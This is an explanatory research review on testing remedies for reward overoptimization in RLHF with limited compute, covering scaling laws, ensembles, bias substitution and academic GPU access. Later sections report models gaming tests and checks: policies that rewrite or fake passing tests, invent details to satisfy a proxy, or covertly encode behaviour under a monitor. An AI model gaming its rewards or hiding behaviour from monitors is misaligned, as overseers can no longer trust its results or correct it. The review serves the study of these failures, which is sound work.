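# How to design decisive experiments on reward overoptimization mitigations when compute is limited

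## What is reward overoptimization, and how is a remedy for it tested?

Reward overoptimization is a failure that arises when developers train a language model against an automatic score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on those predictions. The answers improve at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by the standard the score is meant to represent. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and a good share of the tests follow a design that three OpenAI researchers published in 2022.

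### From preferences to a trained policy

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on human-written answers. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developers collect thousands of these choices.

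These comparisons train the reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number r for each response. Training fits the numbers to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response that scores one point above its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points above should win 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so researchers usually shift all the scores by the same amount to make the starting policy average zero. Mathematics and code often need no learned score, because a program can check the answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks have no such rule, so the reward has to come from human data.

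The last step is to optimize the policy against the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, taken over responses from the new policy.

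Best-of-n is a cheaper form of optimization and involves no training at all: draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u spreads evenly between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence between those two distributions comes to

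KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.4 nats for ten draws, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Tied scores lower the true value, and Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give the formula as an upper bound.

### A model in place of the human

Detecting overoptimization requires measuring the gold reward (the standard that the proxy stands for) at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many points.

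Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The policy wrote pairs of responses to instruction prompts, and the researchers labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, leaving out two smaller ones that did barely better than chance. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimization did not use the gold scores, which they reported in units of the gold score's standard deviation.

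One of the paper's sample questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among thirty thousand, it was a line about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Because results for single questions are this noisy, the curves average over many questions. The pothole answer also shows that a gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgment, which is a limitation of every study of this design.

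### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward gained over the starting policy. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

with a and b fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward climbs and b how soon the climb turns. The second form cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as the researchers note themselves.

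Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (The caption under the paper's plot of predicted peak scores gives a/2b, which is the position of the peak rather than its height.) For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). There, a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·d.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL is 6.25 nats. By the formula above, that is the best of about 1,400 draws. At 60,000 draws the gold reward is still 1.16, and it returns to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion draws. Because the curve is so flat near its peak, an experiment that stops at a few thousand draws will show a plateau rather than a decline. The same values in the reinforcement learning formula put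 the peak at d = e^4, or about 3,000 nats, which is absurdly large, so coefficients do not carry over from one method to the other. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing methods.

Now suppose a remedy halves b to 0.1 but also lowers a to 0.8, which reduces the early gain. At ten draws, the score is 0.81 with the remedy and 0.90 without it. The curves cross at d = 2, or about 150 draws. At a thousand draws, the remedy is ahead, 1.35 to 1.25, and its peak of 1.6 is much further out, at 16 nats. Two groups could therefore test this remedy, one with ten draws and the other with a thousand, and publish opposite results that are each correct for the number of draws used.

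If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, then selecting for high proxy scores raises the expected gold reward by the proxy gain times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). When the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the expected gold gain is half the proxy gain. Noise of this sort shrinks the gain but never reverses it, so a fall in gold reward must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy comes to favour length itself, and optimization keeps lengthening answers past the point where length helps.

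The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to 1,000 draws, and its extrapolation held when they then ran 60,000. They also found that the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though they tested only two policy sizes.

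### What later studies kept

The GPT-3 models in that paper are outdated, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still use its design with other models. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) use it to test the remedies they propose. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) replaces the scalar proxy with a model that reads two stories and picks the better one.

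| Study | Gold reward | Proxies | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 3M to 3B | best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| Xue | 7B reward model | 1.5B | reinforcement learning |
| Ono and colleagues | 8B reward model; GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies | 1B to 3B | reinforcement learning |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | 0.6B to 4B | best-of-n, reweighted samples |
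| Raychev and colleagues | 32B judge | 0.6B to 14B judges | repeated preference training on fresh pairs |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | average of two 8B reward models | 1B to 1.7B | best-of-n, reinforcement learning |

In these studies, gold reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. In the runs of Wang, Du and colleagues, it flattened out while the proxy kept climbing, and by the end 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain. They attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. Xue used a penalty a tenth as large, and gold reward in the untreated runs rose and then declined. If the untreated policy only levels off, a remedy has no collapse to prevent and can at most show a higher plateau.

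Aouad and colleagues varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best attainable gold gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. They left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

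### The families of remedy

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties score each response several times, using several reward models or one model repeatedly, and lower the reward when the scores disagree. They fail when all the scores share the same error. Xue uses a related method that takes little compute, averaging the scores one model gives under differently worded instructions and with different parts of its output layer randomly switched off (dropout).

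A second family of mitigations limits the distance from the starting policy with a KL penalty, with early stopping, or at sampling time. The method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) works at sampling time and needs a small number of gold-scored samples to set its weights.

Other researchers try to make the reward model itself more robust. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this with an information bottleneck, an objective that trains the reward model to discard whatever in a response does not help predict the preference.

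Corrections for known biases remove the reward that a proxy gives for length, lists or other surface features. Wang, Du and colleagues estimated that habits detectable by rules, together with length, explained at most about half of the unbacked proxy gain in their runs. Much of the rest seemed to come from content. Policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, and policies trained against another left most factual questions unanswered.

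Fresh data means collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model during training. The reinforcement-learning curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a and b stay the same in each round and distances add up, k rounds that together cover distance d gain b·d·log k more gold reward than a single round covering the same distance. At the single-round peak, where gold reward is b·d, four rounds would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. Gao and colleagues, who derived the formula, warn that it must break down for large k and that they had not checked the assumptions. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) partly follows this approach by adapting to the policy's internal states as they change.

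The sixth family, hardened environments, applies to tasks where the reward comes from tests or tools. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places rewriting tests and tampering with logs at the top of a four-level scale of exploits. Hardening blocks these exploits, for instance by putting the tests where the policy cannot edit them. Experiments with a gold and a proxy reward model on single-turn prompts have no tests to rewrite, so they give no evidence for or against this family.

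### What makes an experiment decisive

A decisive experiment must meet two demanding conditions. Its possible outcomes must lead informed people to different choices, and at least one of those outcomes must count against the method tested.

The comparison by Ono and colleagues is among the more careful ones, and it includes the results where their own method lost. That method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would move its score to the other side of the group's average. They measured how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones. With a Qwen2.5 policy of 1.5 billion parameters, a rival remedy called BSPO won 78% of these comparisons, the untreated baseline 67% and SignCert-PO 66%. With 3 billion parameters, SignCert-PO won 91%, the baseline 90% and BSPO 63%.

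A developer with a larger model can conclude little from these results. The BSPO figure at 3 billion parameters comes from a single seed (one random starting state), and the researchers used different gold models for the two policy sizes, switching from a reward model of 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 Nano. Size, chance or the new gold model could each have reversed the ranking. On a second benchmark, AlpacaFarm, the larger policy's win rate was 50.8% with SignCert-PO and 47.9% with no reinforcement learning, a gap smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. The researchers also chose every method's settings by gold score, which a developer whose gold standard is human judgment can rarely do.

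A better question is whether a KL penalty improves on early stopping, because either answer would tell a developer what to do. If gold reward at a given KL is higher with the penalty, the penalty is worth tuning. If runs with and without it trace the same curve, early stopping works as well and is simpler. Gao and colleagues found the same curve, but cautioned that the result could depend heavily on training settings.

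Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge for training a policy. In seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly trained a better policy, as rated by the gold model, than judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Yet the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of story pairs, at every size. At 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge, and the latter policy had fallen to 501 by the end. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive, so the case against choosing a judge by accuracy is strong only within this setup.

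Wang, Du and colleagues did the most to ensure that their results could contradict their predictions. They fixed the hypotheses, measures and decision rules before each experiment and logged later changes. Among other questions, they tested whether a policy exploits a reward model more easily when both come from the same pretrained family. Two theories from the economics of regulation gave opposite predictions, because a regulator from the industry it oversees may be either captured by it or better informed about it. Neither prediction held. Reward models rated responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher from the outset, and the advantage did not grow under optimization. This gives developers a reason not to pay for a reward model from a different family to limit exploitation, at least at 1 to 2 billion parameters.

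## Which open questions about mitigations matter most?

A group with a fixed amount of compute can rank its questions by a simple score:

priority = p × s / c

Here p is the chance that the answer changes what developers do, s is how much they lose by doing the wrong thing, and c is the amount of resources needed to answer the question. The chance p is the chance that the experiment gives a clear result times the chance that a clear result differs from what developers already assume. If an experiment has an 80% chance of a clear result, and a clear result has a 50% chance of overturning current practice, p is 0.4. A question scores zero if every answer would lead to the same decision.

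Published runs give a rough idea of c. Ono and colleagues needed 7.5 seconds per training step on eight GPUs for a policy of 1 billion parameters, and 10.7 seconds for 1.5 billion. At 2,000 steps, that is 34 and 47 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), so 40 is a fair figure for one small run. Best-of-n can take more compute than training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) estimate that generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes about 700 GPU-hours, as much as 17 small training runs, although other proxies can score the same responses.

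### A higher peak or an earlier stop

A mitigation can raise the peak of the gold-reward curve or only keep training from going past it. Early stopping already keeps training from going past the peak, and it needs only gold-reward measurements to determine when to stop.

Gao and colleagues found the same gold-reward curve with and without a KL penalty, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty made the gold reward settle sooner but did not otherwise change it. Because the penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, widening the gap between proxy and gold, they left it out of all their other experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), already keeps each update close to the recent policy. This constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

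In a summarization experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, did better than even perfectly timed early stopping of the untreated run. The untreated run's gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then declined, while SignCert-PO finished above that peak. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, its gold reward collapsed along with the baseline's. With a coefficient of 0.01, it won 60% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and the baseline won 21%. These results come from one task and one policy. The win rates also come from the end of training, so the researchers may not have tuned the untreated baseline for its highest peak.

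Researchers also disagree about how to draw the curve. Coste and colleagues tracked gold reward during each run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a separate run to convergence for each penalty strength, because a run in progress may not yet have found the best policy at its current distance. With the first approach, a mitigation that only speeds up training can appear to raise the peak.

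An experiment that crosses four KL penalty strengths (one of them zero) with three learning rates and three seeds, for 36 runs, would settle whether the penalty raises the peak gold score or only acts as a stopping device. The learning rate varies because Gao and colleagues' result may depend on training settings. The experimenters save checkpoints throughout training, pick the best one on one set of prompts and score it on another, because the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the true peak. If the best penalized checkpoint beats the best unpenalized one, with each arm at its own best learning rate, the penalty raises the peak. If they tie, the penalty is a stopping device, which still helps a developer who cannot take gold measurements during training.

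### Ensembles whose members share errors

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles nearly eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, using a different experimental design, concluded that ensembles reduce it but have no effect on several kinds of reward hacking.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 7B gold model, with 25% flipped at random in the noisy condition | human preferences for two tasks, factual-consistency labels for a third |
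| Proxies | 7M to 1.3B | 220M to 3B |
| Differences between the five members | random seed in fine-tuning | random seed in fine-tuning, or in pretraining |
| Final judge | the gold model | a larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
| Main result | no decline under best-of-n with conservative scoring | smaller gains; shared errors remain |

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Under best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance-penalized average needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline in gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty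 of 0.2, which lowered its final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, ensembles of the largest models with different pretraining seeds won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models.

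However, every ensemble member rewarded several of the same bad habits. When the researchers trained a dialogue policy against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, while summaries trained for factual consistency dropped numbers. Disagreement among members is a good warning sign near the training data, but far from it they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that uncertainty estimates based on dropout fail in the same way, which would affect the method Xue proposed.

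How much an ensemble helps depends on how much error its members share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members and an independent part. Averaging k members divides the variance of the independent part by k but doesn't change the common part. If half the error variance is common, averaging five members reduces the total variance by 40%. If 90% is common, the reduction is only 8%. Penalizing disagreement doesn't remove the common part either, because that part produces no disagreement.

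This may explain the conflict, since the members can all learn a human taste for longer answers, but random label flips contain no pattern to learn. The dataset may matter too. Ono and colleagues tested the variance penalty with three smaller reward models, to keep total size equal. The penalty beat the untreated baseline in both settings on AlpacaFarm, the benchmark that Coste and colleagues used, but lost in all four summarization settings, by 59.6% to 66.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

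Later work has moved towards ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes members that share one backbone, members that differ only in small add-on weights (LoRA), and a single model made by averaging several models' weights. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the low-compute ensembles they knew of vary only the fine-tuning, so the members share any errors from pretraining. The deciding experiment would estimate how much of the error variance is common to all members on the optimized policy's own responses. It would test ensembles that vary the fine-tuning seed, the pretraining seed or the model family, and compare them with a single reward model of equal total size. If the common share stays above about 0.8, five members remove at most 16% of the error variance, and a developer should use the compute elsewhere. Part of this experiment is already feasible with limited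 compute, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models.

### Removing one bias and feeding another

Correcting a known bias can shift training pressure to another bias correlated with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define and demonstrate this failure in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of response, with four seeds at each level. Mean length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. Judged only on length and MMLU, the penalty would have looked successful. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance). Accuracy on TriviaQA,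 a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the length penalty stayed at their starting levels on all these measures, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Removing a reward for length can make responses more confident. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each response its starting probability times e^(score/β), up to a constant. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in the starting policy's responses, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedges. If the score is w₁ × length + w₂ × confidence, training shifts average confidence by (w₂ − 0.5w₁)/β. Deleting the length term changes the shift to w₂/β. With w₁ and β both equal to 1, the deletion raises average confidence by half a standard deviation, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged.

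The correlation in this example belongs to the starting policy's responses. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, where the correlation may be different. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution. They define a proxy's reliance on each feature as that feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the proxy on the audit set. The standard correction subtracts one feature's contribution, which makes its coefficient zero there by construction, so checking that coefficient on the audit set cannot reveal a failure. They classify the real outcome by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction:

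| True reward | Other biases unchanged | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful mitigation | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Their first theorem gives four starting policies that are identical in everything on the audit set, including the true reward, but lead to four different outcomes after optimization: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. No statistic computed from the audit set alone can tell these outcomes apart. Their second theorem proves that measurements on the two trained policies' responses can, given a list of the biases to watch. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but researchers can use it to decide what to report.

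They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One reduced the average correlation between reward and length on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. Under best-of-n, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. The other correction preserved an improvement in true reward on four of the five models. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on mitigations. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, twelve reported a better policy without tracking other biases, and thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward.

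The evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker than the evidence of damage. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while factual accuracy fell by 15 points. The drop in accuracy may instead be overcorrection, since a shorter answer may give the model less room to work out a fact. The demonstration also used only one policy and one reward model, and it measured factual accuracy in place of true reward. Adding an arm that penalizes both length and unwarranted confidence could separate the explanations. Accuracy would recover if the shift to confidence caused the harm and stay low if brevity did. Testing the length penalty and the combined penalty at three strengths each, with three seeds, would take 21 runs including three untreated ones. The answer matters beyond length because Wang, Du and colleagues found proxy gain that had no matching gain in true reward and that they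 could not trace to surface habits, so the pressure could move to many other errors.

### Fresh comparisons against algorithmic fixes

Developers can also spend their money on new human comparisons from the current policy. The gain that Gao and colleagues predicted for repeated rounds follows from their reinforcement-learning curve, R = d(a − b·log d). Split a distance d into k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Adding up all k rounds gives

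R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the improvement over a single round is b·d·log k. The extra rounds do nothing for losses that the a term already contains, such as those from random noise in the proxy.

The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add. Gao and colleagues gave evidence only for the second assumption, based on how KL grew during their runs. If both held, k rounds would put the new peak at k times the old distance and k times the old height. Ten rounds would then bring ten times the gain, and no real task allows gains to keep growing like that indefinitely.

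The comparison is harder to make at equal cost. Keeping a and b constant assumes that each round has as much data as the original, so four rounds need four times the labels. Splitting one budget four ways gives each reward model less data and presumably a larger b. If a human comparison costs $1 and a GPU-hour $2 (both assumed prices), 10,000 comparisons cost as much as 125 small training runs of 40 GPU-hours each, so the money for extra labels could instead fund many tests of an algorithmic fix.

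Results are mixed on whether more data makes such fixes unnecessary. Ono and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs from 116,000 to 2.3 million and found that SignCert-PO's advantage over the baseline was largest with the fewest pairs. Past about a million pairs, the proxy reward model overfitted and both methods did worse. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped as the data increased. Both studies drew all their pairs from the starting policy, so neither tested the effect of fresh pairs sampled from the policy during training, which Coste and colleagues named as an open question.

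A fair test compares one round with four, each with and without the best available fix, at the same total number of labels. With three label budgets and three seeds, this takes 36 runs. If four rounds without the fix beat one round with it, developers should pay for labelling first. Labels from a gold model cost almost nothing, so experimenters must price them as human labels for the result to apply to real projects.

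### Policies that tamper with their tests

A policy may be able to change the program tests that supply its reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion) on LeetCode problems, with 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. They left the test function writable and never prompted the models to change it. Both models followed the same sequence across five seeds. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they returned to tampering, this time with print statements that always pass, and tampering became dominant. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions counted towards each update, the relapse came sooner, which suggests that a shortage of reward from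 correct solutions drives it.

Their remedy uses representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to concepts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences contrasting an illegitimate shortcut with an honest approach, and computed the direction as the average difference in activations across 60 of them. During training, a response that scores above its group's average in this direction loses part of its reward. The stronger version of the method cut Phi-4-mini's tampering on test problems from 99.9% to 24.9%. With the tests locked, the model solved 12.0% of problems, against 1.2% without the remedy and 15.2% for a model trained without write access. A language-model judge that penalized apparent cheating cut tampering to 31.6%, so a developer can get much of the benefit without looking inside the model.

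Wu and Tang describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every response in a group. That would give all the responses equal scores and no penalty, so the actual procedure must be different, and anyone repeating this work will need the code.

Several mitigations for learned reward models do not work when the whole reward comes from a program. An ensemble does not help, because every copy of a tampered test returns a pass. SignCert-PO uses the final layer of a reward model, and bias corrections edit a learned score. KL penalties and early stopping do apply, but every run in Wu and Tang's main comparison included a small KL penalty of 0.001, and the untreated models still tampered.

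The claims for SignCert-PO and the shortcut penalty therefore come from two separate setups. A common test would compare the untreated baseline, a stronger KL penalty, early stopping, the judge, the shortcut penalty and locked tests in one environment where tampering is possible. Five seeds for each of these six arms make 30 runs. Locked tests belong in the comparison because Wu and Tang themselves say that restricting write access is generally simpler than intervening on activations. If locked tests do as well as the best training-time method, developers should focus on permissions. The case for a training-time method would then depend on whether it stops exploits that permissions cannot block, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

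### Policies that exploit the reward on purpose

Gao and colleagues distinguished the failures they measured from adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its proxy. They judged their GPT-3-era models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might not hold once models became capable enough.

Small models provide some evidence that current failures are simpler than this. In Wu and Tang's runs, tampering rose with the shortcut direction, while a deception direction tracked it only weakly. But Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy trained under a monitor learned to encode its behaviour covertly. They also cite a case where safety training worked on prompts like those used in training, while misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Mitigations that rely on internal signals seem especially vulnerable, because a policy can keep more of its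 reward by lowering its shortcut score while still taking the shortcut. Wu and Tang's penalty gives no bonus for scores below the average, which weakens but does not remove this incentive.

A mitigation's success against a weak policy is little evidence that it will work against a strong one, but a failure is informative at any scale. Researchers can therefore start by helping a small policy cheat, either by describing the proxy's weaknesses in the prompt or by fine-tuning the policy on responses known to fool the proxy. They can discard mitigations that fail this test. The rest need to be tested against policies strong enough to find the exploits themselves, perhaps with ten times as much compute.

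### The ranking

The scores below use a 1-to-10 scale for stakes and 40 GPU-hours per run (400 for the last question). The values of p and s are rough judgments, and the scores leave out staff time and human labels.

| Rank | Question | p | s | GPU-hours | Priority per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does removing one bias feed another? | 0.6 | 5 | 840 | 3.6 |
| 2 | Do remedies carry over to policies that tamper with tests? | 0.4 | 9 | 1,200 | 3.0 |
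| 3 | Does a remedy raise the peak or stop training earlier? | 0.5 | 7 | 1,440 | 2.4 |
| 4 | Do ensembles help when members share errors? | 0.4 | 4 | 1,200 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Does fresh data beat a fix at equal cost? | 0.3 | 5 | 1,440 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Do remedies survive deliberate exploitation? | 0.2 | 10 | 12,000 | 0.2 |

Bias substitution comes first because testing it takes little compute and a clear answer would change what every paper on bias correction has to measure. Test tampering has higher stakes, since the same failure can affect any system trained on executable checks. Its p is lower because developers can lock many tests whatever the experiment finds, and building a sound environment takes staff time that the table leaves out. The peak question ranks third because of the compute it needs, but its untreated runs can serve as the baseline for the substitution experiment, so a group should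 run the two together. The three priorities differ by less than the error in the guesses behind them, so their order could easily change. All three experiments would take about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Ensembles have lower stakes because a developer who gives them up can still use a larger reward model or a KL penalty. Fresh data comes after them because it should be compared with the best available fix, which the earlier experiments would identify. Deliberate exploitation has the highest stakes but the lowest priority per GPU-hour, because a full test needs large policies and a reassuring result at small scale would convince few people. The assisted-cheating test needs no more compute than the other small experiments and is worth adding to whichever runs first.

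## Why do academic groups struggle to test mitigations at scale?

A university group with four GPUs could run the three top-ranked experiments, about 3,500 GPU-hours in all, in 36 days. But those experiments use policies of at most about 4 billion parameters, and a developer will want to know what happens with a much larger one. Few university groups can test this because they have little hardware, and testing for overoptimization takes far more compute than ordinary training of the same model.

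### What a university group can use

The most quoted figures on academic compute come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024), a survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions. It ran for three weeks in April 2024 and was advertised by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60% of respondents were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped ones could keep four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU at the time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At 41% of respondents' institutions, a job could not run across several machines, which limits an experiment to the GPUs in one machine.

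Larger datasets give numbers similar to those from the fifty volunteers, a small sample in which people short of GPUs may be overrepresented. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of four GPUs among papers at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two and 12% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware that year had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, almost exactly that of four A100s (the generation before the H100).

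Published GPU counts probably understate what a project needs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare their answers with the reported number for 140 papers. Respondents had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46% of these cases and fewer in 15%. Some said the difference came from experiments that were left out of the paper.

No newer survey of access to compute seems to have replaced the 2024 one. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited its findings that respondents could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no cloud budget.

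Four GPUs running without a break supply about 35,000 GPU-hours a year.

| Job | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Three top-ranked experiments | 3,480 | 36 days |
| Test of deliberate exploitation | 12,000 | 125 days |
| One large run | 16,000 | 167 days |
| One very large run | 100,000 | 2.9 years |

The last two rows are single runs, with one method and one seed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) covers runs of this size, and its fitted curves leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fits less stable. Four GPUs would need 16 days to get that far. One large run would take 167 days, longer than the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey, which lasted 123 days.

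Training takes even longer on slower hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, takes 8 days on four H100s, 18 days on four A100s and 77 days on four RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards. If the 16,000 GPU-hours are H100 hours, the large run would take about a year on four A100s and more than four years on four of the gaming cards. A realistic test may need even more compute, but outsiders cannot say how much because companies do not publish the compute behind the closed models of 2026.

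Universities own far more than four GPUs, but many researchers share them. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 H100s, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Princeton's 300 GPUs could finish the 100,000 GPU-hour run in two weeks if nobody else used them. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. An equal share would give each user about 3,100 GPU-hours a year, slightly less than the three top-ranked experiments need.

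### Why these tests cost more than fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains one model on prepared text until its results on held-out data stop improving. A test of overoptimization needs several models at once and has to continue past that point.

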